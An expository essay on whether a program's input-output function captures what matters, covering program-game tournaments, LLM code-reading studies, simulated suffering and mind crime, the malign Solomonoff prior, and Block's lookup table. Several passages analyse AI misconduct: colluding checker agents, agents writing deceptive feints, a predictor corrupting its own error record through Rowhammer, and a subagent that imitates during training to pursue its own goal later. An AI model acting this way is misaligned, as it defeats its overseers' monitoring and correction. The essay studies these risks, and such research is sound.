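Programs that analysed their opponents did badly in a 2013 tournament. According to Glass, it was the only open contest in which arbitrary programs received each other's source code, and the top three ignored that code and played randomly. A later tournament gave entrants a safe built-in way to simulate opponents. The 2013 result shows that entrants found it hard to write programs that could use another program's source code. It is weak evidence about equilibria, because those assume that every player has already found a best response.

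Large language models can do some of this reading. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The answer depends only on the strategy's function, so the researchers also tested the models on disguised code, with the comments removed and every name replaced by a meaningless string.

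The most accurate model, o4-mini, was right on 87.6% of the original programs and 84.2% of the disguised ones. A much smaller model, Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters, was right on 75.1% of the originals and 65.6% of the disguised ones when it reasoned step by step. The models' predictions changed when only the names and comments did, so a player that relied on them would sometimes treat two programs differently even though they do the same thing. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may read code better.

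In a second experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had the model Kimi K2 write programs for repeated games. Agents played ten matches of ten rounds and could read their opponent's previous program before writing a new one. Only agents instructed to deceive wrote feints into their code, but they did not score substantially more than their opponents. Cooperation in these games may result as much from ordinary reciprocity over many rounds as from reading source code, so the experiment provides little evidence about the one-round dilemma.

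Glass has players submit strategies in ordinary English instead of programs. A language model reads both strategies and decides whether the first player shares a sum of money or keeps it all. In his tournaments, strategies that shared with cooperators and took from exploiters did better than strategies that always shared or always took. Rewording a strategy affects the outcome less than it would with CliqueBot, but the model can misread a cooperative strategy as a hostile one.

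### How much a player can see

In practice, a player may know something about the opposing program without having its full text. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program a belief, which is a probability for every program the opponent might have submitted. A program cooperates if its belief gives enough probability to opponents it would cooperate with under full information. They call the required probability the program's caution. Transparency measures how much the belief reveals about the opponent, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (exactly which program it is).

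They tested this on eight programs, including DUPOC and CUPOD, in a prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs were 3 for a lone defector, 2 each for mutual cooperation, 0 each for mutual defection and −1 for a lone cooperator. They also simulated populations in which programs with higher payoffs became more common. With full transparency, every simulated population ended in full cooperation, although mutual defection was also an equilibrium.

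With partial transparency, cooperation appeared abruptly. In one set of tests, the beliefs came from behavioural signals, which compare programs by how often they act differently against the same opponents. With caution at 0.8, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47, but at 0.48 there was a fully cooperative equilibrium, and every simulated population reached it.

Duclaux and colleagues repeated the tests with signals based on the similarity of the programs' code. At a caution of 0.5, full cooperation required a transparency of 0.07 with these signals and 0.14 with behavioural ones. The comparison covers only eight programs, so it doesn't show that code is generally more informative than behaviour. The results also depend on an assumption about two of the pairings, whose outcomes are unknown because of an open question about the length of proofs. Under the opposite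 assumption, programs still cooperate at high transparency, but there is no single threshold, and 95.9% of the populations reach full cooperation at full transparency, rather than 100%.

A designer who has AI agents check each other's work wants to prevent mutual cooperation between them, because it would be collusion. So it may be better for the agents to know less about each other.

Duclaux and colleagues also prove that some kinds of information can't sustain cooperation in any amount. If each player can always switch to a program that looks the same to the opponent but takes any action they like in the actual match, equilibria without randomisation produce only the outcomes they produce in the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection. For example, a player might see the opposing program's behaviour against a hundred test opponents but not its source code.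 The other player can then submit a program that cooperates in all hundred tests and defects in the real match, unless the program can't tell the real match from a test.

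## Checking whether the computation contains simulated agents

In program games, a program's workings matter because another player reads its code. They may also matter when nobody reads the code, if running the program involves simulating a person. Garrabrant's main example in *Functional Side Effects* is a pair of such programs that compute the same function, unlike the two versions of Omega he compared in Newcomb's problem.

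### Two programs that return 0

The programs Omega 1 and Omega 2 each simulate the same person for an hour and then return 0. Omega 1 tortures the simulation throughout, while Omega 2 serves the simulation's values as well as it can. Garrabrant asks the person which program they would prefer someone to run. The table adds a third program for comparison.

| Program | Output | Running time | What happens inside |
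|---|---|---|---|
| Omega 1 | 0 | one hour | an hour of torture |
| Omega 2 | 0 | one hour | an hour that serves the simulation's values |
| "return 0" | 0 | an instant | no simulation |

The argument has five steps.

1. Omega 1 and Omega 2 return 0 whatever their input, so they have the same input-output function.
2. The person would rather someone ran Omega 2.
3. This preference cannot be about outputs, including outputs in cases that never arise, because those are all the same.
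4. The person would have the same preference even if they never learned which program ran, so it is not about what they will come to believe.
5. The function therefore leaves out something that the person cares about.

These two programs provide the kind of example needed to support Garrabrant's claim that the input-output model oversimplifies, because they compute the same function but differ in something other than speed. Adding running time to the output fixed the model of the password check, but it doesn't distinguish these two programs because both then return (0, one hour).

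The argument depends mostly on step 2, and Garrabrant adds the condition that the person does have a preference. That preference can be mistaken. Whether simulations feel anything is a question for the philosophy of mind, and if they don't, someone who chose Omega 2 to prevent suffering had no reason to. So "Which program should run?" fails the substitution test only if what happens to a simulation matters. But even someone who thinks there is only a 10% chance that simulations can suffer has a reason to object to replacing Omega 2 with Omega 1. The replacement changes neither the output nor the running time, so it has no benefit to weigh against a 10% chance of an hour's torture.

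### What a compiler may do with them

Suppose a programmer writes Omega 1 as three instructions.

1. Set s to a detailed description of the person's present state.
2. Do the following 3,600 times: replace s with the state that the person would be in after one more second of torture.
3. Return 0.

An optimising compiler can detect that the third instruction doesn't use s, and that the second ends after a fixed number of repetitions, so removing it cannot make a program halt that would otherwise run forever. The compiler may therefore delete the first two instructions, which leaves "return 0". The same reasoning reduces Omega 2 to "return 0". In a language that calculates values only when they are needed, the simulation would not run even without this optimisation, because returning 0 doesn't require s. The machine would not carry out the torture that the text of Omega 1 still describes.

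Deleting Omega 1's simulation is a good result, though an accidental one. Deleting Omega 2's removes an hour that the simulated person would have valued, and people disagree about whether it is a loss if someone never comes into existence. A compiler that must preserve only the function may also replace "return 0" with Omega 1. No practical compiler would do this, but only because the result is slower. Proving that a compiler preserves functions therefore does not protect anyone the program simulates.

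The compiler could not reduce a predictor in Newcomb's problem in this way, because the predictor's output depends on what the simulated person chooses. But if the compiler found a shortcut that always gave the same prediction as the simulation, it could use that instead. The boxes would then hold the same money, but no simulated person would have experienced the deliberation.

### Objections to the example

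In Newcomb's problem, someone can say that the agent responds only to beliefs about Omega. Similarly, someone could object here that the only harm is the person's dislike of the thought of Omega 1 running. Garrabrant answers this in step 4 with a thought experiment in which a switch selects one of the programs and a drug makes the person forget having touched it. Afterwards, their beliefs will be the same whichever program they selected. If they would still take the trouble to select Omega 2, they care about which program runs. Someone who cares only about their own experiences might not bother, unless they suspect that they are the simulation, as the causal decision theorist does in Neal's version of Newcomb's problem.

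The objection that only the function matters, including its outputs in situations that never arise, is somewhat persuasive in Newcomb's problem. It does not work for Omega 1 and Omega 2, which both return 0 for everybody. Garrabrant conceded that "side effect" was a poor term, but the argument about these two programs does not depend on it.

The commenter who called simulating someone an output added that this depends on one's assumptions about anthropics, the study of how to reason about which observer one might be. If the interface includes the treatment of simulated people, Omega 1 returns (0, torture) and Omega 2 returns (0, values served). The two programs then compute different functions, and the question of which to run passes the substitution test. Anyone who gives this reply agrees with Garrabrant that the original interface leaves something out. The new output is unusual because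 no caller receives it. Anyone with a clock can measure how long a password check takes, but nothing that leaves Omega 1 reveals what happened during the hour. Filling in the second entry requires examining the program and recognising which part of it is a person.

The same commenter imagined Omega running the simulation inside a rotating black hole, or somewhere else with no causal connection to the person outside. It seems paradoxical that this simulation should affect the person's behaviour, and the commenter suspected a fault in the person's decision theory. The paradox is weaker for Omega 1 and Omega 2 than for Newcomb's problem. Someone who chooses which program to send into the black hole determines what happens there, even if no signal comes out. Caring about the result is no stranger than caring about a ship's crew after losing radio contact. If no influence can get in either, a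 causal decision theorist can ignore the simulation, because the decision has no causal effect on it. A functional decision theorist might still take the simulation into account if it computes the same decision function, but the two theorists would then be disagreeing about what a decision affects.

Another defence of the function is that only the final state of the world has value. Suppose both Omegas erase the simulation before they return 0, and so leave the machine's memory in the same state. If only final states count, neither program is better than the other. One participant in an online discussion of whether a simulation could skip the middle of a scenario answered this view with a case that involves no computers, in which someone tortures a person and then erases the memory of it. Anyone who thinks the torture is wrong believes that the states before the final one matter too. The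 participant argued that, for the same reason, a program that skips the torture cannot determine how bad it would have been.

The other participant agreed that the middle matters, but suspected that any program that works out how the world looks after torture must produce information that approximates a simulation of the torture, though this information might be so diluted that it had little moral weight. The suspicion is false in at least one simple case. If the erasure restores the person exactly to their starting state, a program can find the correct final state by copying the initial one, without simulating any torture.

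### Mind crime and tests for personhood

A program can also simulate people by accident, when someone asks it only for good predictions. In *Nonperson Predicates* (2008), Yudkowsky warned that an AI that models the world around it may form models of people that are themselves people. He compared this with astronomy, where early models of the planets used epicycles that looked little like the real solar system. Later models tracked simplified planets from moment to moment, accurately enough to reveal Neptune from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. The most accurate model of a human being might likewise track the person's thinking in enough detail to be a person, though not necessarily the same one. If asked whether it was conscious, this model would give the same answer as the original person, for much the same reasons.

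A predictor may also test a huge number of hypotheses. Yudkowsky considers an AI that creates trillions of models that are themselves people, and each person dies when new evidence disproves the model. The AI's only output might be an ordinary forecast of what someone will say next.

Nick Bostrom called this kind of harm "mind crime" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Malignant AI failure mode*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes it as the mistreatment of morally relevant computational processes. Bostrom considered it one of three ways a project to build superintelligence could end in an existential catastrophe. In the other two, the AI satisfies its goals in a way its programmers did not intend, or turns much of the accessible universe into infrastructure for some goal. Someone later objected that mind crime doesn't fit this classification, because humans outside the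 computer could go on living as before.

Arbital's *Mindcrime*, an article on AI alignment, places the harm inside the computation, "irrespective of its external behavior". It also gives an example in which nobody is modelling a human. The most efficient way to allocate memory among a system's processes might be a small, conscious agent that can reflect on itself. An engineer who watched only the system's outputs would see only that memory was being allocated correctly.

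To prevent such harm, someone has to know which programs contain people. Yudkowsky proposed a test that can be wrong in only one direction. He called it a nonperson predicate. If N(p) is the test's result for program p, the requirement is

p is a person ⟹ N(p) = 1.

A result of 0 guarantees that the program is not a person, but a result of 1 means "don't know", because N may also return 1 for programs that are not people. N does not require a full theory of consciousness, only a way to recognise some processes that are definitely not conscious. Yudkowsky suspected that in practice nobody could resolve their confusion about half of the problem without resolving the rest.

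A test that returns 1 for everything meets the requirement but is useless. A slightly better one might return 0 for any program that halts within a thousand elementary steps, assuming that is too few to simulate a person. The program "return 0" and many small calculations would pass this test, but no realistic model of human behaviour would. Yudkowsky admitted he had no nontrivial test to offer.

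Such a test has to examine the program itself. If Omega 1's simulation is a person, N must return 1 for Omega 1, but it may return 0 for "return 0", which computes the same function. Containing a person is then an intensional property, so Rice's theorem doesn't apply to it. Arbital describes a different obstacle, which is that a test cannot approve every program in a class if programs in that class can carry out any computation. Even gravity simulations might not be safe as a class, because an enormous system of orbiting bodies could encode a computer, which could encode people.

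Running a suspicious program to test it may also cause the harm that the test is supposed to prevent. Bogdan Butnaru pointed out that evaluating a program with the predicate must not itself involve mind crime. The thousand-step test avoids this problem because it stops early, but a similar test that ran each program for a trillion steps might create the people it was meant to detect.

Yudkowsky allowed for using several tests at once and clearing a program if any of them returns 0. This clears more programs, but a mistake in any one test is enough to clear a program that contains a person. If each of ten tests independently had a 1% chance of containing such a mistake, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%.

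One reader of the post asked why the designers had to solve this problem before building the AI instead of leaving it to the AI. The answer was that the AI would have to understand consciousness without simulating anything conscious in the process. Another reader thought that personhood comes in degrees, since people care less about a dog than about a human, and less still about a fly. A yes-or-no test could allow for this by counting any degree of personhood as personhood, but it would then clear fewer programs.

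A third reader wondered whether an AI could still reason properly if it had to exclude some hypotheses about people. The reply was that the ban need only restrict how the AI considers a hypothesis. The AI could still study a model's abstract properties without running the model, provided that this study also passed the test. Users of a predictor want its forecasts, so they lose nothing if it computes the same forecasts by a mechanism that contains no simulated people. It is unknown whether any such mechanism can forecast human behaviour accurately.

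According to Arbital, a list of forbidden mechanisms would probably not be enough. An AI that cannot use the most effective way to model humans will look for the next best one, which is unusually likely to be a loophole that nobody thought to test for personhood. Arbital suggests instead building AI systems that do not model minds in detail at all. This would limit what they can do, because many ordinary tasks involve other minds. Even following the instructions for a toaster oven involves working out what their writer meant.

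### Agents that shape a prediction

Omega 1's victim has no influence on the output, but in 2016 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that agents inside a predictor might shape its predictions on purpose. The evidence for and against this consists entirely of theoretical arguments about ideal or future predictors, and nobody has found such agents in a real one.

Christiano's argument starts with the Solomonoff prior, a way of assigning probabilities to strings of symbols by considering every possible program. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, a retelling of the argument, introduces it as an answer to the question of how probable X is, for any finite string X. In a common form, and leaving aside technical conditions that keep the sum finite, the weight of a string x is

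M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)),

where the sum covers every program p whose output begins with x, and ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. To predict the next bit, the predictor compares the weight of x followed by 0 with the weight of x followed by 1. Suppose that only two programs fit the data so far, one 1,000 bits long and the other 1,010, and that they disagree about the next bit. The shorter program has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times the weight of the longer one, so the predictor gives its answer a probability of 1,024/1,025, about 99.9%. No real machine can calculate the full sum, because the prior is uncomputable.

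Only a program's length and output affect the sum, so a program that simulates a universe full of agents counts as much as any other program with the same length and output. In effect, the predictor applies an input-output model to its own hypotheses, and Christiano's argument depends on this. He imagines that people connect a camera to an AI, use the prior to predict what the camera will record, and base economically significant decisions on the predictions.

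1. Some short programs simulate whole universes in which intelligent beings evolve.
2. The beings realise that a predictor in another world may be running their universe as one of its hypotheses.
3. They guess which features of their universe the program writes out as data, and they take control of those features.
4. They pick at random some important decision that depends on such a predictor, and they broadcast the data that the predictor will have seen. One possible pick is the record of the camera on Earth.
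5. If the broadcast matches the camera's record so far, the predictor keeps their program as a plausible explanation.
6. At a moment of their choosing, the beings broadcast something else. The predictor returns it as a forecast, and people who act on the forecast do what the beings want.

Most of the beings' broadcasts will match nothing, and the beings do not need to know which ones succeed. Relying on luck does reduce the program's weight, because the weight falls as the choices it needs become less probable. Christiano notes that this penalty can be small. If the beings have only a 1% chance of making such an attempt, the penalty is log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits.

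Cohen objected that the beings cannot see what their universe's program outputs. In his example, the beings know their laws of physics, but the output rules have 80 entries with three options each. That leaves 3⁸⁰ possibilities, or about 1.5 × 10³⁸, and nothing the beings observe favours one over another. Christiano replied that they could aim at many possible rules at once and ignore any they cannot influence. He expected the beings to have a large advantage over the people who built the camera, because those people had not tried to make its record easy for any such rule to pick out.

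Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, concentrate on how long the beings' program would have to be. Christiano had suggested that an honest program needs so many bits to specify the camera's location that a program with scheming beings could be shorter. Cohen and Hutter answer that the beings also have to hit on the right location, which is equally improbable. They compare the beings' program with one that picks an important and exploitable world directly, without any beings to do the picking. Both need some number of bits, e, to single out Earth among such worlds, and another number, l, to specify where on Earth the data come from. If d bits describe what makes a world important and exploitable, and b bits describe a universe whose beings broadcast data from such worlds, the lengths are

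direct program: d + e + l
program with beings: b + e + l.

The comparison therefore depends only on b and d. The beings' program has about a million times the weight of the direct one if b is 20 bits smaller than d, and about a millionth if b is 20 bits larger. Cohen and Hutter expect b to be larger, because the beings would need both intelligence and a willingness to spend resources on a plan whose success they could never verify. Christiano agreed in the online debate that the answer depends on such constants, but thought the direct description was unlikely to be shorter. Neither side has calculated b or d.

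Cohen and Hutter also argue that if Christiano were right, the same reasoning should lead people to believe that something like Descartes' demon, an imaginary deceiver who controls everything a person experiences, has been feeding them data all their lives. This objection makes Christiano's conclusion hard to accept, but it does not identify which step is wrong. Christiano claims only that the argument might apply to the advanced AI systems people will actually build.

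### Processing that stays inside the predictor

Christiano's beings act on the world through the predictor's forecasts. A predictor might also affect the world through the physical process of computing. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes considered this possibility for predictors that train on recorded data, where the right answer is already fixed, so a forecast cannot affect it.

Byrnes distinguishes a processing step's effects within the intended algorithm from its effects through the outside world. Effects within the algorithm would be the same if the program ran under encryption in a sealed bunker at the bottom of the ocean. Every step also has some outside effect, even if it only gives off a little heat, but that effect is usually not why the step is there.

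Some memory chips have a defect called Rowhammer, in which reading one row of memory repeatedly can flip bits in the rows next to it. Two predictors could return the same forecasts while one of them also reads memory in a pattern that, on a defective chip, would corrupt the stored record of its errors and make that predictor look more accurate. On a chip without the defect, the two have the same input-output function, so no test of their forecasts there can tell them apart.

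Byrnes therefore holds that whether a predictor's processing is of the safe kind depends on its internals and not just on its input-output behaviour. If the predictor runs a billion machine instructions, none of them may be executed because of its expected effects outside the algorithm. He was fairly confident that a predictor with this property would not be dangerous, but he had only a low-confidence hunch that training would produce one.

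His hunch rests partly on how training adjusts a network's parameters. Let f(θ) be the error the predictor should have with parameters θ, and F(θ) the error the machine actually records. The two are equal unless the predictor corrupts the record. The usual training method uses the formula for f to work out how to change each parameter. It does not use F, so it does not push the parameters towards values that corrupt the record.

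Another researcher replied that training might still produce a predictor that plans to affect the world, even if nothing selected for planning, because such a predictor was the simplest one that did the job. Byrnes thought that a predictor that couldn't plan in the real world would be simpler and predict equally well, though he was not certain. Another concern was that text predictors need to understand security exploits to predict what security researchers write. Byrnes agreed, but he thought a predictor could understand exploits without treating its own processing as an event in the world.

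### Subagents in imitation learners

Cohen and Hutter defend a similar conclusion for imitation learners, systems that learn to predict what a human would do and then act on the prediction. Their opening argument uses only the input-output function. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, so a system whose outputs achieved this would be a very poor imitation of a human. The argument holds whatever mechanism produces the outputs, but it assumes that training has produced a good imitator.

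The rest of the paper responds to arguments that something inside the system could spoil the imitation. One such argument, which Cohen and Hutter attribute to Yudkowsky, is that good prediction requires decisions about what to think about next. A goal-directed part of the system, or subagent, might make these decisions and then realise that it could predict better if it took over the world and used all available resources for the task.

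To act on this idea, the subagent would need a model of how its choices affect the world. Cohen and Hutter compare two models it might learn. One covers only the effects of its choices within the computation, up to when the prediction is complete. The other also includes effects on the computer as a physical object on Earth. Both explain everything that has happened so far, because engineers build computers so that their calculations don't leak into the surroundings. The narrower model is simpler, so the subagent should learn that one. It would then have no reason to look for a leak like the one in the Rowhammer example, even if one existed.

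One reply is that a system that predicts people needs a detailed model of Earth anyway, and Earth includes the computer. Cohen and Hutter answer that a model for choosing actions must also give the consequences of actions the subagent does not take. A model of Earth contains only the actions that happen, and connecting it to the other possible actions takes extra machinery, which makes the model more complex.

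They also consider a system that simulates human planning and therefore contains a planner. Given a goal, such as manufacturing computers, and a set of possible keystrokes, the planner might find keystrokes that would send the right emails and make the right payments. But some other part of the system would have to carry out the plan, and simulating human planning doesn't provide that part.

The most elaborate of these arguments concerns a subagent that imitates people during training so that it can pursue its own goal afterwards. Cohen and Hutter adapt the argument from a 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues, who claimed only that this might happen. That paper discussed reinforcement learners, which are systems that learn to act in ways that earn reward. To imitate people well, the network must contain a part that works out what a human would do. During training, the subagent only approves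 that part's answer. Cohen and Hutter compare it to a monarch who never makes a decision, a role that requires no thought.

Training would probably alter such a subagent, because each example changes the network's parameters, including those that make up the subagent. To protect itself, the subagent would have to keep all the changes to its parameters near zero, but its only real choice is whether to approve the imitation. Cohen and Hutter conclude that training would degrade the subagent or put its parameters to better use.

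This reasoning holds only if the right answer always comes from recorded human behaviour. Cohen and Hutter do not extend their conclusion to reinforcement learners, which choose actions for the reward they bring, even when those actions are unlike a human's.

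## Judging whether a mind depends on more than input and output

Running Omega 1 is cruel only if the person it simulates has a mind. Omega 1's input-output function can't settle this, because the program returns 0 whatever happens inside it. But we could instead consider the inputs and outputs of the simulated person, who receives simulated sights and sounds and returns words and movements. Suppose a programmer replaces the simulated brain with a different program that returns exactly the same words and movements, including the cries of pain. The replacement suffers as much as the original if having a mind is an extensional property, but it may feel nothing if having a mind is intensional.

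### Block's machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued that intelligence is intensional, meaning that it depends on more than a system's inputs and outputs. By "intelligence" he meant having thought or reason, not being clever. He argued against a definition based on the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The definition counts a system as intelligent if it can reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. Block described a machine that can do this but, in his view, does not think.

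1. Programmers list every string of sentences that people could type in an hour and that reads as a conversation in which one party always replies sensibly. For consistency, they might use the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give.
2. The judge types a sentence, A. The machine finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
3. The judge types C. The machine finds the strings that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence, and so on for the rest of the hour.

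The machine meets the definition, but Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster" because all it does is search a list. If he is right, a person who thinks and a lookup table that doesn't can have the same function on histories, so the question "Does it think?" fails the substitution test.

Block compared the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by relaying their moves, as Wegner's chess-playing machine does. The man's games are no evidence that he plays well. But Block thought the machine was unintelligent because looking up a reply is too simple a process, not because it relayed other people's answers. A table formed by cosmic accident would relay nobody's answers, and he considered it just as unintelligent. He admitted that he could not say exactly what richer process intelligence requires, but he did not require it to resemble human thought. He thought Martians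 who behaved like people but processed information differently would still be intelligent.

The argument applies to movement as well as conversation. A creature's eyes might deliver only grids of black and white dots, like a newspaper photograph. There are finitely many such grids, so there are finitely many sequences of them in a given time. A table that paired each sequence with a movement could control a robot.

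### A table too big to build

Such tables are enormous. The judge could send 27¹⁰⁰ different 100-character messages using only the 26 letters and the space. Block estimated the size of his list by assuming 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences and 100 sentences in an hour. He also described a smaller version, a tree that stores one reply to each remark the judge might make. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, allowed the judge messages of up to 500 characters, made up mostly of common words, and about 50 exchanges.

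| What the table covers | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| One message of 100 characters | 10¹⁴³ entries |
| Block's hour, as a list of whole conversations | 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings |
| Block's hour, as a tree in which the judge types 50 of the 100 sentences | 10⁷⁵⁰ branches |
| McDermott's 50 exchanges, as a tree | 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰ nodes |

McDermott's total is low, since allowing 10³⁶⁷ messages at each turn gives more than 10¹⁸⁰⁰⁰ combinations over 50 turns. The difference has no practical effect, because the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, too few for even the smallest of these tables to exist.

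Block replied that his argument requires only that the machine be logically possible. His opponents had proposed a definition, and a possible counterexample refutes a definition even if it never exists. He added, less persuasively, that matter might be infinitely divisible somewhere, so a table of any size could fit inside a head.

His main reply works against the definition, but someone judging an actual program can ignore the table if they know the program runs on an ordinary computer, which could not store 10¹⁴³ replies. A long and sensible conversation with such a program is then good evidence that it does more than look up answers. Behaviour can be good evidence of thought even if thinking is not the same as behaving.

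### The answer from computational complexity

Scott Aaronson discusses a more ambitious reply in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011). It comes from the debate over John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment meant to show that a program could pass the Turing test without understanding anything. Critics objected that Searle encouraged people to imagine a crude program, much like a giant lookup table. If a compact, efficient program passed the test, they argued, one would have to suppose that it represented abstract concepts, learned and reasoned to explain how it managed with so little memory and time.

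The table grows exponentially with the length of the judge's message, while an efficient program's work grows polynomially. Lengthening the message from 100 to 200 characters increases the table from about 10¹⁴³ entries to about 10²⁸⁶. If a program's work grows with the square of the message's length, the same change only quadruples the work. On the critics' view, the table would not be conscious, but an efficient program that computes the same function would be, because it is efficient. Aaronson finds this view extremely interesting but is reluctant to take a position on it.

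He himself uses the table more modestly. People usually judge each other to be conscious after a short exchange, so he sets a generous limit of 10²⁰ bits on any conversation that matters. A table of all conversations up to that length is finite, and a computer can in principle follow any finite table. Anyone who wants to prove that no computer can pass the Turing test must therefore argue about the resources the computer would need, and nobody knows how to prove that those resources must be exponential.

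The philosopher Daniel Dennett made the complexity reply to Block in 1978. He suggested amending the definition so that a system is intelligent only if it replies sensibly without an exponential explosion of search. Block answered, correctly, that this concedes his point, because it adds a condition on how the system produces its replies. The amendment identifies a part of the mechanism that might matter, but it does not rescue the input-output model.

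Block also thought that the amendment would not work. If it requires a system to avoid exponential growth altogether, it may exclude people, whose brains might only delay that growth for long enough. If delaying it is enough, some cut-down version of his machine might qualify. He then described a computer that calculates a person's behaviour from the movements of all the particles in their body. To continue for another hour, it solves the same equations for another hour, so there is no exponential growth. Block held that this computer arguably doesn't think either, though he acknowledged that his case was incomplete.

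This example is much more contentious than the table, because the particle computer simulates a person, as Omega 1 does. If Block is right about it, perhaps Omega 1 tortures nobody. Many who dismiss the table would disagree, since a detailed simulation goes through states that correspond to those of a brain. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) is sceptical of using resources to decide such cases at all. It holds that the table shows only that enough memory can reduce computing to a minimum, and that code which mostly "computes" rather than "solves" is irrelevant to the philosophy of mind.

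### Might the table have a mind?

McDermott questions whether the table is as stupid as a toaster. He first rules out tables filled in by hand. If an actor answers the judge live as Aunt Bertha, the judge is talking to the actor. If a huge team of actors records a reply to every possible next message, the judge is still talking to actors, with a short delay. The team can work two messages ahead, then three, until it has recorded the entire conversation in advance. McDermott finds no stage at which the judge stops talking to minds.

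McDermott then describes a way to make the table without actors. He supposes that psychologists have a program that models Aunt Bertha's thinking, leaving aside whether it feels anything. In an hour, the program can go through only a finite number of states. We can draw each state as a point and each message from the judge as an arrow to the next state. Because the program remembers the conversation, it almost never returns to an earlier state, so the drawing is a tree of the same kind as Block's. An automatic optimiser could in principle convert the program into this tree. He concludes that anyone who grants mental states to the original program should also grant them to the optimised one.

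An optimiser only has to preserve the function, as the compiler does when it deletes the simulation from Omega 1, so McDermott needs a further reason to think that his conversion also preserves the mind. To fill in the replies, the optimiser must find out what the model would say in every conversation, and perhaps it can do so only by running the model. Any thinking might then happen while the optimiser builds the tree, not when the judge uses it. Still, McDermott's example makes Block's verdict less secure. Each point in the tree stands for a complete state of a program that may well think, so showing that none of the thinking survives requires an argument, not just a comparison with a toaster.

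### Unrolling a recurrent network

A similar conversion creates a difficulty for theories of consciousness. In a recurrent neural network, signals can travel in loops, so a unit's activity can affect the same unit later. In a feed-forward network, signals travel only one way. A single recurrent unit can keep track of whether it has received an odd number of 1s. It starts at 0 and changes its state whenever a 1 arrives, so the inputs 1, 0, 1 take it through the states 1, 1, 0. Three units in a chain can do the same job if each handles one input and passes its state to the next. The outputs are the same, but no unit in the chain affects itself.

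Any recurrent network that runs for a limited time can be unrolled in this way, with a separate copy of its units for each step. In 2019, Doerig and colleagues used this fact in their unfolding argument against causal structure theories, which hold that consciousness depends on how a system's parts affect one another, regardless of outward behaviour. The best known of these theories is integrated information theory (IIT), which holds that a purely feed-forward network is not conscious.

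1. Scientists test theories of consciousness against what people report and do, such as pressing a button when they see a flash.
2. A recurrent network and its unrolled twin give the same reports and press the same buttons.
3. A theory that ties consciousness to recurrence implies that the first may be conscious and the second is not.
4. No test of behaviour can confirm this difference.

*Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020) concludes that experimenters cannot directly test the predictions of such theories, because the process that supposedly produces consciousness need not accompany any particular behaviour.

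Defenders of IIT had already accepted the second and third steps. *Consciousness* (2014), a statement of the theory, accepts that a feed-forward network can reproduce the outputs of a network with feedback for a limited time and still have no integrated information. It treats behaviour as a good first guess about consciousness in organisms that evolved by natural selection, but not in machines. This distinction is somewhat reasonable, because the feed-forward network usually needs many more units and connections to produce the same outputs, so it would have been unlikely to evolve.

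Other theories, such as recurrent processing theory, can be interpreted in two ways. This theory holds that perception becomes conscious when later stages of processing send signals back to earlier ones. According to *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), this recurrence could be a feature of the algorithm or of the physical causal structure. The unrolled odd-number network computes the same intermediate states as the original in the same order, so someone who cares only about the algorithm might treat the two alike, while someone who requires physical feedback cannot. A table of final answers lacks both the physical feedback and the intermediate states.

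If having a mind depends on physical structure, it is not a property of a program. Two machines with differently built chips could both run the text of Omega 1, and under IIT one could in principle have a mind and the other not. Listing every state that a system goes through would not be enough to tell either. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) points out that two systems can go through the same transitions between whole-system states but differ in how their components interact. For example, two binary digits can count repeatedly from 0 to 3 in the usual code, 00, 01, 10, 11. The right-hand digit then switches at every step, whatever the left-hand digit is. With the code 00, 01, 11, 10, the system still cycles through four states, but each digit's next value depends on the other digit.

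### Two networks with one function

*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the unfolding argument small enough to work out by hand. The example uses integrated information, φ, which is unrelated to the φₘ used earlier for the function of program m. Roughly, φ measures how much of its power to constrain its own past and next states a system would lose if it were cut into parts in the least damaging way. The calculation has three steps.

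1. Find the past state and the next state that the present state constrains most strongly.
2. Try every permitted way of cutting connections between the parts, replacing each severed signal with noise, and measure in bits how much of that constraint each cut destroys. A system of four units has 150 such cuts.
3. Select the cut that destroys the least per severed connection. φ is the total amount that this cut destroys, up to a limit set by the states from the first step.

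If someone can disconnect a part without any loss, φ is zero.

The recurrent network has four units, each either on or off. At every step, each unit takes input from the other three and should switch on if an odd number of them are on. The units do this correctly with probabilities 0.78, 0.80, 0.83 and 0.85. The other network is a feed-forward chain. Its first unit is on with probability 0.5, and each later unit copies the one before it correctly with probability 0.697. In both networks, an experimenter sets the first unit and reads the output two steps later, from unit 1 of the recurrent network or unit 3 of the chain.

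If the recurrent units made no errors, the output would always equal the input. Unit 1 influences its own later state by three routes, through units 2, 3 and 4. Each other unit influences it by two routes, and two reversals cancel out. Each error reverses the result, so the output equals the input if the number of errors along the way is even. For a unit that is correct with probability p, let a = 2p − 1. Multiplying these values for the four units gives

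0.56 × 0.60 × 0.66 × 0.70 ≈ 0.155,

and the output equals the input with probability (1 + 0.155)/2, or about 0.578. In the chain, the output equals the input if both copying steps are correct or both are wrong, which has probability

0.697² + 0.303² ≈ 0.578.

The starting states of the other units make no difference in either network, so the two have identical input-output laws.

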